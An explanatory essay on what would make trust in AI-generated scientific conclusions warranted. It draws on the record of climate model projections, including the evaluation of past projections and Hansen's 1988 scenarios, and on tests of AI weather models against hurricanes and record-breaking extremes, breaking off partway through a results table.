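# How AI-generated scientific conclusions could earn warranted trust: lessons from climate projections

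## What makes trust in a model's conclusion warranted

Climate projections calculate how the Earth's climate would respond if greenhouse-gas emissions followed a stated path. Research centres make them with very large computer programs. Since 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has reported what they imply. AI systems now also produce conclusions that bear on policy: forecasts, syntheses of published research, data analyses and mathematical findings.

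A minister who receives an AI-generated scientific conclusion faces much the same problem as one who receives a climate projection. Nobody in the ministry can check it line by line, and often nobody anywhere can. It may concern sea level in 2090, which is too far off to wait and see whether it was right. The minister has to decide whether to rely on it, and on what grounds.

### Trust, warrant and acceptance

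In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) distinguish trust from trustworthiness. People trust a system when they believe it can do a stated task and accept the risk that it will fail. The system is trustworthy if it can actually do the task. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test for this, they propose measuring how far people trust the system, making the system better or worse, and measuring trust again. If trust does not change, something else was producing it, such as a well-designed interface. On this definition, people can hold unwarranted trust even in a good system, in which case they avoid harm only by luck.

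Warranted trust is trust placed in something that is reliable for the purpose, because of evidence that it is reliable. This differs from public acceptance, since an opinion poll can show that most voters believe a projection without giving any reason to think the projection is sound. Trust can exceed reliability or fall short of it, and both mismatches do harm. Jacovi and colleagues link excessive trust to misuse and insufficient trust to disuse.

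Trust in a model makes sense only for a particular use. Philosophers of climate science call this adequacy for purpose. A model may be good enough to explain the rise in global temperature and still be a poor guide to rainfall in one valley. Trust in a conclusion can also be firmer than trust in any model behind it. Parker (2024) gives an example in *Climate Science*, a book on how the field reaches its findings. The claim that greenhouse gases caused most of the recent warming would hold even if the models had considerable errors, because the best estimate of the warming these gases caused is larger than the total observed warming. Reflective particles from human activity have offset part of the greenhouse warming. Evidence from outside the models also supports the claim.

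Trust can also rest on an institution. In a review of Eric Winsberg's book *Philosophy and Climate Science*, Santana (2018) reports that Winsberg advises lay people to check that the scientific community is well-ordered rather than study the science, because even climate scientists master only a few parts of their subject. Santana doubts that this settles the matter, and cites research in which people who learned the basic mechanism of warming became more accepting of it, while some sceptics dismissed evidence of well-run institutions as part of the conspiracy. Both findings concern acceptance, though, and Winsberg's advice could be the right way to find out whether trust is deserved even if it persuades few of the people who withhold it.

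### How a climate model works

The simplest climate model fits on one line. The sunlight that the Earth absorbs must balance the heat that it radiates, so

S(1 − a)/4 = eσT⁴

Here S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (about 1,361 watts per square metre), a is the share the planet reflects (about 0.3), σ is a physical constant, and T is the surface temperature in kelvins. The 4 appears because a sphere has four times the area of the disc it presents to the sun. The greenhouse effect is represented by e, a number between 0 and 1. If e is 1, meaning there is no greenhouse effect, T is 255 kelvins, or −18°C. If e is 0.61, T is 288 kelvins, or 15°C, which is close to the real average.

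Anyone can check that arithmetic. But the modeller sets e to 0.61 because that gives the right answer, and the formula can't be used to work out how e changes as carbon dioxide builds up, or what happens to the monsoon. Climate scientists use much larger models for such questions.

Climate models divide the atmosphere, the oceans and the land surface into a three-dimensional grid. In the atmosphere the grid points are typically about 100 kilometres apart, in some 50 layers. At each point the program stores values for variables such as temperature, pressure and wind. It calculates how those values change over a short interval from the conditions at that point and its neighbours, using equations from fluid dynamics and thermodynamics that express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* puts the interval at 10 to 30 minutes.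 The program updates every point and repeats the calculation for the next interval, until it has simulated a century. Researchers then calculate statistics, such as a region's average summer temperature over some decades.

A cloud is much smaller than a box 100 kilometres wide, so the basic equations cannot produce one. Modellers instead write a parameterisation, a simplified formula that estimates the combined effect of the clouds in a box from quantities the model does calculate, such as the box's temperature and humidity. These formulas draw on both theory and observation, and they contain numbers that nobody knows exactly. Adjusting these numbers until the output fits chosen observations is called tuning. Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017), in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, describe it as a fundamental part of the work that modellers should document more systematically.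 In their survey of modelling groups, which the climate scientists' blog RealClimate summarises, almost every group tuned the balance between incoming and outgoing radiation, usually through the cloud settings. When modellers have tuned a model to match a set of observations, the match gives less reason to trust its later predictions of the same quantity than an untuned match would.

Climate models normally produce projections of what would happen if emissions followed a given path, rather than predictions of what will happen. In its 2021 report the IPCC found that warming by 2081–2100, compared with 1995–2014, would very likely be 0.2 to 1.0°C on a low-emissions path and 2.4 to 4.8°C on a very high one. Either projection could be sound even if the world follows neither path. Specifying an emissions path does not remove all uncertainty about human behaviour, however. Santana points out that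 people may also change how much sunlight the land reflects, through farming and building, or try to engineer the climate.

Chaos limits climate projections less than it limits weather forecasts. Small errors in today's measurements grow until a forecast for a particular day much more than a week away is usually worthless. A climate projection describes the spread of weather over decades, which can be calculable even when the order of events can't be predicted. Parker explains that the main uncertainty in many projections is how to represent processes such as clouds with the computing power available.

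### Three kinds of AI system

The AI systems that produce scientific conclusions differ a good deal in what a checker would have to check.

A learned simulator does a similar job to a weather or climate model. Its developers train a neural network on past weather, or on the output of conventional climate models, by adjusting millions of internal numbers until the network estimates the next state of the atmosphere or ocean well. It outputs physical quantities on a grid, so researchers can compare them with measurements.

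Language models can read many papers and write a synthesis of them. A reader can check whether each cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. It is much harder to see which relevant papers are missing, or whether the synthesis gives a weak study too much weight. Judging these things requires assessment, meaning an expert judgement of what a body of evidence supports and how firmly.

Research agents are language-model systems that carry out a whole study. They search for material, write and run code, look at the results, decide what to try next and write the report. An agent's conclusion may depend on an early choice, such as which data to discard, that is missing from the report. Checking the conclusion therefore requires a record of the agent's steps as well as the report.

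### Opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave uncheckable computation its standard name, epistemic opacity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the elements of it that bear on whether the result is justified, and essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for that person to know them all. Rough arithmetic shows why a climate model is essentially opaque. A grid with 100-kilometre spacing and 50 layers has about 2.5 million boxes in the atmosphere alone. At 20 minutes a step, simulating a century takes about 2.6 million steps. A person checking one box update per second, without sleeping, would need more than 200,000 years.

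That opacity comes from quantity alone, and even a program whose every line was clear would have it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) quotes Winsberg on a second kind, in which the people who build and use climate models do not always fully understand which features account for the models' successes and failures. One reason is that modellers adjust each component to suit the others and compensate for their faults, so a good overall result may hide two errors that cancel. Winsberg and Johannes Lenhard have argued that it is therefore largely impossible to trace a failure to its source. Other philosophers disagree, and point to cases in which modellers did find the source.

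Neural networks make this second kind worse. A number in a cloud formula has a physical meaning, so a scientist can judge whether its value is plausible. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, observes that in a deep network it is unclear whether any single number represents anything, so nobody can trace an error to a particular number and correct it there. Commercial secrecy can add a third kind. If a company declines to publish a system's training data or internal numbers, outsiders cannot inspect even the parts that a human could in principle follow.

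### Is a record of reliability enough?

Philosophers have given two main answers to opacity. One holds that a user may rely on an opaque process if it is reliable. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, build on Alvin Goldman's theory of knowledge, in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to yield true beliefs. They apply this to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. Nobody needs to survey the steps, but researchers do need grounds for calling the simulation reliable, and Durán and Formanek name four:

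- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that recur across differently built models;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself.

Each ground for trust also needs support. A researcher who relies on a testing method needs reasons to think the method is sound. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

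Past accuracy alone is weak grounds for trust, as Rathkopf accepts, because a high score on old data does not guarantee that the next result will be correct. Generative AI models also hallucinate, meaning they produce false outputs that come from the model itself and not from its data, and Rathkopf argues that no redesign will eliminate this entirely. Rathkopf's solution is to judge the whole workflow around the model. For example, AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, sometimes predicts an orderly fold for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. The workflow ranks many candidate structures, penalizes those in which atoms overlap impossibly, and gives each region a confidence score. The developers tested those scores on proteins that were not in the training data.

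In a second example, from weather forecasting, SEEDS takes a few conventional forecasts and generates hundreds more, typically 512, to show the range of possible weather. Any one of them might combine a temperature and a pressure that cannot physically occur together. Such errors do little damage if they are uncommon and are not all biased in the same direction, and the developers checked the resulting probabilities against past weather they had kept out of training. In both examples, the safeguards draw on what scientists already knew about proteins or the atmosphere. Rathkopf concludes that where such knowledge is missing, it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow.

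The other answer is that users must understand why a system works. The climate scientist Reto Knutti, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wants models to "do the right thing for the right reason", because scientists use them under conditions in which no one has tested them. A cloud formula tuned to the twentieth century may fail in a world three degrees warmer, and the twentieth-century record may contain no sign of the problem. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado makes a similar argument against computational reliabilism. He argues that using a model rigorously requires knowing how and why it fails, which deep networks generally don't allow.

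Reliabilists can reply that science has often relied on instruments whose users could not explain them. This is a good reply for tools used under the conditions in which they were tested, but it does not answer Knutti's worry. Reliabilists have reason to share that worry, because a test is evidence only if the tested cases resemble the ones to come. Jacovi and colleagues make this resemblance a condition of any trust based on performance. Someone therefore has to judge whether a warmer atmosphere, or an unfamiliar research question, is similar enough to the tested cases in the respects that matter. That judgment requires understanding, but it can be understanding of the atmosphere rather than of every number inside the network. Doboszewski and Elder add a practical rule for their own field, astronomy, where nobody can visit the object under study. They say machine learning should be trusted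 only where other methods provide independent checks on its results.

None of this requires the minister to understand the model. An explanation of a system's reasoning helps only people who already know what good reasoning in that subject looks like. The minister has to depend on experts who have that knowledge, and so also needs evidence about the experts.

### Questions that reality corrects, and questions it does not

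How much these disagreements matter depends on the question. Some questions are verification-rich, meaning that people can test an answer repeatedly and get the results soon. Forecasters can check tomorrow's forecast against tomorrow's weather, and they get thousands of such checks a year. A laboratory can determine the structure of a protein, and a computer can check a formal proof. An opaque system that works on such questions can build a track record quickly, and if it is unreliable, people will probably find out.

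Other questions are verification-poor, a term from a study in which scientists revised a climate assessment drafted by Google's Gemini. No repeatable test can settle these questions soon, so answering them depends on weighing evidence. One example is what the climate will be at the end of the century. The IPCC's *Annex I*, a glossary, gives 30 years as the classical period for averaging weather into climate, so a single observed result takes that long to collect. If the world never follows the emissions path a projection assumes, the projection can never be checked directly. Whether a body of research supports a policy can also be verification-poor, even when every paper in it reports a repeatable experiment.

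The division also exists within individual systems, where people can check some of the work but not all of it. A learned simulator may have an excellent record of forecasting the weather a week ahead but no record of projecting the climate of 2090. A language model that cites every paper correctly may still misjudge how much weight each one deserves. Success on the part people can check is some evidence about the rest, but how much is open to dispute. The next nine cases test six practices that might justify trust in the part they can't check: track records, checks on a system's components, the use of multiple models, stated uncertainty, openness, and standing institutions.

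## Past projections of global warming compared with what happened

Climate scientists have published projections of global temperature since 1970, so we can now compare the early ones with decades of measurements, though we can't yet check projections for 2100. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic comparison.

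Hausfather and colleagues searched for papers from the 1970s to the early 1990s that gave both a projection of future temperature and the carbon dioxide levels it was based on. They found 11 papers containing 14 projections, and added one from each of the IPCC's first three reports, for a total of 17. The oldest came from models of only a few equations. They compared each projection with measurements from its year of publication until 2017, or until the projection ended, so the original modellers could not have tuned their models to those measurements.

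### Two tests of 17 projections

The simpler test compares the projected warming trend with the measured one. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two trends included zero. Ten of the 17 projections passed, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

A good model can fail this temperature test because the modeller also has to assume how greenhouse gases and other drivers of the climate will change, which depends on economies, technology and politics. If the assumed drivers grow faster than the real ones, even a model with perfect physics will project too much warming. Climate scientists measure these drivers in watts per square metre, by how much each one changes the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it radiates.

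Hausfather and colleagues therefore added a test that adjusts for the drivers:

1. Divide the projected temperature trend by the trend in the drivers that the modellers assumed. This gives the degrees of warming for each watt per square metre.
2. Multiply by 3.7 watts per square metre, the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. The result is roughly how much the model would have warmed by the time carbon dioxide had gradually doubled.
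3. Do the same calculation for the real world, using measured temperatures and the best estimates of how the drivers actually changed.
4. Compare the two results, again allowing for uncertainty.

As a formula,

implied response = 3.7 × (temperature trend ÷ driver trend)

In practice they fitted a line to temperature against the drivers, which gives nearly the same answer when both rise steadily. They counted only human drivers, because a volcanic eruption changes the energy balance faster than the temperature can respond. The result is smaller than the climate sensitivity, which also includes the later warming that occurs as the deep ocean heats up.

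Fourteen of the 17 projections passed the driver-adjusted test. Nine of those also passed the temperature test, and the other five did not. Two projections failed both tests, including one from 1971 whose model responded far too weakly to carbon dioxide. The remaining projection, published by J. Murray Mitchell in 1970, passed the temperature test but failed the driver-adjusted one.

### Hansen's 1988 scenarios

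The most disputed of the 17 projections came from James Hansen's group at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. They featured in Hansen's 1988 testimony to the US Senate, which brought global warming to wide public attention. The group ran one model with three sets of assumptions. Scenario A assumed high emissions, Scenario B was the one the group considered most plausible, and Scenario C assumed drastic cuts. The last column of the table uses figures from RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons* as of January 2026. The measured trend over the same period was 0.23°C per decade.

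| Scenario | Assumed growth in drivers | Temperature test | Driver-adjusted test | Trend since 1984 (°C per decade) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% faster than in reality | Too warm | Pass | 0.35 |
| B | 27% faster than in reality | Too warm | Pass | 0.29 |
| C | Roughly none after 2000 | Too cool | Response too strong | 0.15 |

Scenario B, from Hansen's group, projected about 54% more warming between 1988 and 2017 than people measured. It also had the drivers of warming grow 27% faster than they did, mainly because the group expected more methane and more halocarbons, a family of industrial gases that includes refrigerants. For the same increase in these drivers, the model warmed about 21% more than the real world did (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty of the data.

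The wrong guess about emissions thus accounts for more than half of the error. The remaining 21% may include an error in the model's physics, since Hansen's model had a climate sensitivity of 4.2°C and the IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 3°C. Part of the 21% comes from comparing models, which use air temperature everywhere, with measured records, which use water temperature over the oceans. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that this difference makes models look about 7% too warm.

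The adjustment fails for Scenario C. This scenario came from the same model, so in principle it should have given the same result. But its drivers barely grew after 2000, while the oceans were still warming in response to earlier changes. Dividing the continued warming by almost no growth in drivers makes the model look too sensitive. The method is reliable only when the drivers rise fairly steadily.

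Scenario B projected more warming than had occurred by its thirtieth anniversary in 2018, and critics attacked it again for this. A government that had planned for Scenario B would have planned for too much warming. But the overestimate did not show that the model's physics was badly wrong.

### Why a good fit proves less than it seems

Adjusting for the drivers raised the number of passes from 10 to 14. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming that the temperature would stay the same. The average score was 0.69 both with and without the adjustment.

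The adjustment improved some projections' scores and revealed errors in others. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere would respond to carbon dioxide at once, ignoring the time the oceans take to absorb heat, so they projected too much warming for a given driver. They also left out every driver except carbon dioxide, which made the total driver grow too slowly. The two errors partly cancelled, so the projected temperatures were about right. Mitchell's projection scored 0.91 on temperature before the adjustment and 0.41 after it.

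*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify a model of any natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. A mathematical proof deals with a closed system, where every symbol has a fixed meaning, but a model of the Earth is open because its inputs are incompletely known, its grid leaves out small-scale processes, and the measurements used to check it rest on their own assumptions. Even when the model's output agrees with the data, a different model might have agreed equally well, or two errors might have cancelled out.

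They concluded that observations can confirm a model only by degrees. More observations, and more varied ones, make it more probable that the model's basic picture is sound. They say this is true of every scientific hypothesis, so it gives no special reason to distrust climate models. Their evidence from groundwater models is more troubling. They cite a review of five studies that checked how such models had performed, and none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Some misrepresented the underground system. Others failed because conditions changed unexpectedly, or because the modellers had fitted them to a few years of data that did not cover the natural range.

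Tuning raises a related problem for hindcasts, which are simulations of periods that have already happened. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, dispute the usual rule that scientists must never use the same data both to tune a model and to support it. They take a Bayesian view, in which data support one hypothesis over another if the first makes the data more probable. Suppose one type of model can match the twentieth-century record with some choice of settings, and a rival type cannot match it with any. The record then supports the first type over the second, even though modellers also used the record to choose the settings. If both types can match it, the record does not help to choose between them.

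In *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, Steele and Werndl (2016) are more favourable to the usual rule than in their earlier paper, and find that some statistical methods uphold parts of it. One is cross-validation, in which researchers fit a model to part of the data and test it on the rest. The dispute matters less for the 17 projections, because no one in 1975 could tune a model to the temperatures of 2005.

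The count of 14 out of 17 has weaknesses. The projections were not all independent, since three came from Hansen's 1988 model and two from a 1981 paper by the same group. Some passed partly because the uncertainty was wide. The IPCC's 2001 projection had a driver-adjusted skill score of 0.76, with a range of −0.13 to 0.98. The assumption of no change is also easy to beat once warming is under way, though it was a fairer comparison in 1970, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for some decades. Finally, every test concerned only the average global temperature.

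### What fit adds to physical theory

Judging models by their adequacy for purpose makes that last weakness easier to handle. Someone who wants to know about future warming should test how a model's temperature responds to greenhouse gases. Researchers have done so with the trend from 1981 to 2017, when greenhouse gases changed significantly and other drivers did not. Parker contrasts this approach with the mirror view, on which a model is better the more accurately and completely it represents the climate overall, so a good average score across many variables counts in its favour whatever it is for. Choosing the right test for a purpose takes judgment, and Parker notes that reasonable choices can lead to different rankings of the models.

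Even a well-chosen test measures only accuracy about the past. In its 2007 report, the IPCC acknowledged that no one can directly test how far that accuracy carries over to the future, because no period with measurements had changes in climate drivers like those expected this century. Knutti and colleagues (2017) accept that the alternative, basing confidence on an understanding of the relevant processes, is partly subjective.

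Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn (2017), in *Building Confidence in Climate Model Projections*, treat a model's fit with observations as one of three reasons to trust its long-term projections. The other two are that other models give similar results and that established background knowledge supports the model. They say that the three reasons together can make a good case that the model is adequate but cannot guarantee it, and that further information can strengthen each reason.

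For global temperature, all three are strong. The projections have matched later measurements fairly well. The conservation of energy and the way carbon dioxide absorbs radiation are well-established physics. Models of very different complexity also agree that adding greenhouse gases warms the planet. According to Parker, if a newer model with finer detail and fewer omissions gives much the same projection as its predecessor, the earlier result probably did not depend on the simplifications that the newer one removed.

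The case is much weaker for many local projections, where models often disagree and theory gives less guidance. Hargreaves and Annan (2014) similarly judged the broad projections credible, including faster warming over land than over sea, but found little evidence that models could be trusted on fine regional detail or on changes from one decade to the next.

### Predictions of things nobody had measured

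Modellers can also gain credit for predicting something other than the long rise in temperature. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991, it put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, which formed a reflective haze. Hansen's group ran their model with an estimate of the haze and published the result in January 1992. They correctly forecast about half a degree of cooling, greatest in late 1992, and a return to record warmth later in the 1990s.

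The Pinatubo eruption also let researchers check the effect of water vapour. Cooler air holds less water vapour, a greenhouse gas, so the drying should add to the cooling. In 2002 Brian Soden and colleagues found that a model matched the measured cooling when it included this effect and cooled too little without it. The same process adds to the warming when carbon dioxide heats the air. Pinatubo is a weaker test of slow processes, because the haze lasted only a couple of years.

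Temperatures in the stratosphere, the layer that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, help test what is causing the warming. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the surface and cool the stratosphere, where the extra gas radiates more heat to space. A brighter sun would tend to warm both. Continuous satellite measurements, which began more than a decade later, show that the stratosphere has cooled, although ozone loss caused part of the cooling. RealClimate compares trends at three levels of the stratosphere with those in nine recent models.

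*Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reports another success. Models predicted that the loss of ozone would push the westerly winds of the Southern Hemisphere towards the pole, and that the shift would stall once ozone began to recover. Measurements show both the shift and the stall, and a model that only continued past trends would not have predicted the stall.

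### Where the models have failed

Simpson and colleagues sorted 27 features of the climate by how well models reproduced their measured trends. They counted ten successes, six clear mismatches, four uncertain cases and seven partial successes, in which models got the direction of the trend right but its size wrong, or may have been right for the wrong reasons. These counts don't measure the overall accuracy of climate models. Simpson and colleagues note that a mismatch is probably easier to publish than a success, and that anyone who checks enough regions and periods will find some mismatches by chance.

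The most prominent mismatch is in the tropical Pacific. Most models show the east warming faster than the west over recent decades, but the temperature difference between the warm west and the cool east has grown. Simpson and colleagues compared 495 simulations with measurements for 1979 to 2023. Only one simulation showed a trend as large as the average measured estimate, and only 20 exceeded the lowest estimate. Natural swings in the ocean there are large but would rarely produce a gap of that size.

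Simulations in which the eastern Pacific warms more also tend to have more global warming, so the error in the eastern Pacific has probably made models warm too much globally. Yet the world has warmed more than this relationship would predict from the small warming in the eastern Pacific. A model corrected only for the Pacific might therefore warm too slowly, which suggests that some of the good agreement on global temperature comes from errors that cancel.

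Arctic sea ice raises the same worry. Simpson and colleagues cite a study of an earlier generation of models, in which only simulations with too much global warming lost as much ice as the real Arctic. Models have also missed the long cooling of the Southern Ocean surface and the faster summer warming of western and central Europe. They show the air near the ground becoming moister in dry regions, but measurements do not.

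Climate models correctly projected warming in the tropical troposphere, the layer of air below the stratosphere, but overestimated how much. In *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*, Roy Spencer, a satellite scientist who has long criticised climate models, reports that all 39 models he examined warmed more than satellites, weather balloons and reconstructions from weather data indicated. Simpson and colleagues agree that most simulations warm too much there. They suggest several causes, including the Pacific error, natural variability, excessive sensitivity in some models and faults in the measurements.

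Faulty data did explain some earlier disputes. The first satellite and balloon records showed little warming of the troposphere, and researchers later found errors in them. An apparent increase in winter cold extremes, which models did not reproduce, disappeared once researchers accounted for changes in measurement locations. Corrections have also moved data away from the models, which makes them less suspect than if scientists corrected only data that disagreed with the models. A recent revision greatly reduced the warming in the satellite record that had shown the most tropospheric warming, and so widened the gap between models and observations.

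### The record warmth since 2023

Global temperature set a record in 2023 and another in 2024, when it reached 1.47°C above the 1850 to 1900 average. In December 2025, Hausfather compared three generations of climate models with observed temperatures through October 2025. Skeptical Science republished the article as *Comparing climate models with observations*.

Models run around 2004 closely match the warming since 1970, while those run around 2011 show about 10% too much warming. Models run around 2020 show nearly a quarter too much, because some of them are too sensitive to carbon dioxide. Over the past two decades, however, the newest models come closest, and the two older generations warm too slowly.

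Most of the period since 1970 had already happened when these models were run, so a good match over that period is largely a hindcast. The years after 2004 test the forecasts of the oldest of the three generations. For trends that start in about 2003 or later, the measured warming is above the range that covers the middle 90% of that generation's simulations. This time the models warmed too little, which the good match since 1970 does not show.

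Hausfather thinks it is too early to say whether the gap between projected and observed warming will last. The world has warmed by about 0.4°C per decade over the past 15 years, but that period began with a strong La Niña, which temporarily cools the planet, and ended soon after an El Niño, which warms it. Hausfather attributes 0.27 to 0.3°C per decade to human activity, compared with about 0.2°C for much of the time since 1970. A similar argument arose in the opposite direction over the apparent slowdown in warming from 1998 to 2012, which largely vanished in later years and with better data. One reason to take the present gap seriously, according to Simpson and colleagues, is that the Earth's surplus of absorbed energy has grown faster since 2001 in measurements than in models.

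Data for the rest of 2025 did not settle the matter, and RealClimate called the basic story similar to the previous year's. *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official projections say* (Aris, August 2026) reported a study's argument that the models scientists had set aside as too hot were the accurate ones.

The warm years have also made Hansen's Scenario B look more accurate. Its trend since 1984 is now about 26% above the measured trend, compared with 54% for 1988 to 2017, though part of the difference comes from the earlier starting year. The smaller gap doesn't make the 1988 guess about methane and halocarbons any more accurate, which is a reason to keep reporting the driver-adjusted result alongside the temperature comparison.

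### What made the record count as evidence

These comparisons are useful because the modellers published their projections in advance, including the drivers they assumed as well as the temperatures. Without the drivers, nobody could now test Hansen's physics separately from his guess about emissions. Publication also keeps failed projections on record. The 1971 projection that failed both tests is still in the journal *Science*, and Hausfather and colleagues' search rules required them to include it.

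The comparisons also depended on unchanged records of the original results. Hausfather and colleagues took the numbers from published tables and formulas, or read them off printed graphs where there were none, so they did not need to run the old models again. RealClimate includes a set of models in its yearly update only if a public archive of the results already exists, and notes that many archives are hard to find or closed. Researchers could likewise check an AI system's forecasts after its developer had withdrawn it, if someone had stored the forecasts and the assumptions behind them.

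The temperature measurements were largely independent of the models. Hausfather and colleagues used five temperature records from different groups, although these records share many of the same thermometers. The researchers were less independent, since one of them, Gavin Schmidt, works at the NASA institute that produced both Hansen's projections and one of the five records. But their code and data are public, so a critic can repeat the analysis with different choices.

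Finally, there has to be a physical reason to expect past success to continue. Theory predicts that warming will stay roughly proportional to its drivers as long as the drivers change slowly and the deep ocean has not warmed much. Both conditions held well enough in the twentieth century, so the ratio of warming to its drivers measured then can help predict warming over the next few decades. The ratio is less reliable if emissions fall quickly or the deep ocean has had centuries to warm.

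## AI weather forecasts and AI climate simulators

Hansen's 1988 projections took three decades to check, but an AI weather system can build a long track record within a year. Developers now want to use similar systems to simulate the climate decades ahead. Whether success at forecasting weather is a reason to trust these systems' climate simulations depends on what the systems learn from past weather.

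### Training on past weather

A learned simulator needs a complete record of past weather to train on, but measurements from weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps. Most developers use ERA5, a reconstruction by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF combined old measurements with a physical weather model to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere hour by hour. Developers usually train on the years since 1979, the satellite era.

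Training typically works through this record in short steps:

1. Give the network the state of the atmosphere at one moment, such as the temperature, humidity and wind at each grid point.
2. Have the network estimate the state six hours later.
3. Measure the error against ERA5.
4. Adjust the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, then repeat with other moments from the record.

To make a forecast, the operator starts the network from today's weather and feeds each output back in as the next input. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps of six hours each. The starting point usually comes from a physical model, which turns the latest measurements into a global map. A climate simulation can use the same loop for much longer. Simulating 1979 to 2024 takes about 67,000 six-hour steps.

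How developers measure error in training affects what the network forecasts. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring winds of 10 or 30 metres per second. If training penalises the square of the error, the best single forecast is 20, even though neither outcome is 20. AI models that give a single forecast, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, therefore tend to smooth out extremes.

Newer models avoid this by producing an ensemble of possible forecasts. Google's GenCast starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a plausible weather map remains. Its successor, WeatherNext 2, combines four separately trained networks and adds small random changes for more variety.

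### How forecasters score a model

An ensemble gives probabilities, so forecasters need a way to score them. For a yes-or-no event they use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 30% chance of rain scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry, and lower is better. For a quantity such as temperature they use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

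CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − H(z))² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower. H(z) is 0 for z below the observed temperature and 1 for z at or above it. A forecast does well if it puts most of its probability close to the observed temperature. Forecasters also check calibration, which means that it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) scored temperature forecasts over the world's land for 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a CRPS 25% lower than ECMWF's physical ensemble, and GenCast's was 17% lower. Some of this advantage probably comes from removing routine biases, since a simple statistical correction of ECMWF's forecasts lowered their CRPS by 14%.

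ECMWF brought its AI system, AIFS, into daily service in 2025 and runs it alongside the physical model. Tandon (2026) interviewed ten experts for the climate news site Carbon Brief in *Experts: How are climate scientists using artificial intelligence?* One of them, William Collins of the University of East Anglia, calls AI systems "absolutely competitive" with the world's leading physical forecasts. In November 2026, Gavin Schmidt similarly wrote in *AI and climate modeling update* that AIFS and Google's newer WeatherNext 3 do well and sometimes beat the physical models on short-term measures.

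The evidence for these judgements accumulates fast. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated forecasts for 2022 from 708 starting times, checking each forecast at five points up to ten days ahead. That makes 3,540 global maps per model in one year. The maps are not independent, because one heatwave can affect many neighbouring places and several successive forecasts. Even so, they provide more evidence than a fifty-year projection published today, which will have a single result, in 2076.

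### Forecasting hurricanes after training without them

Having many checks is less useful if they all cover ordinary weather. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model that advances in six-hour steps. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

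Sun and colleagues trained five versions of the model on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. For another, they removed every sample with a Category 3, 4 or 5 tropical cyclone anywhere in the world, and for others they removed such storms only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific. They then tested the versions on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest class.

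The version trained on many weaker cyclones but no major storms could not extrapolate to forecast Category 5 storms. The versions that lacked strong storms from only one ocean in their training data did better in that ocean than this version, which suggests that they had learned something from strong storms elsewhere.

All the versions forecast global weather about equally well. Major cyclones cover so little of the globe that failing to forecast them barely changes a model's average score. A forecast centre that checked only the usual scores could have chosen the version without major storms and not noticed the problem until a Category 5 storm arrived.

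### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Sun and colleagues created a gap in the data artificially, but record-breaking weather provides a natural test because it is by definition outside what a place has experienced before. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) compared AI models with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast. The AI models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much. Sebastian Engelke, a co-author, says in Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that AI models are "relatively constrained to the range" of their training data.

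Zhongwei Zhang, who led that work, then joined Tobias Biegert and others to find out why studies disagreed. They counted a record whenever the weather exceeded the 1979–2017 extreme for that place and month. The table shows their results for record heat in 2022, combining forecasts made one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per record observed |
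|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

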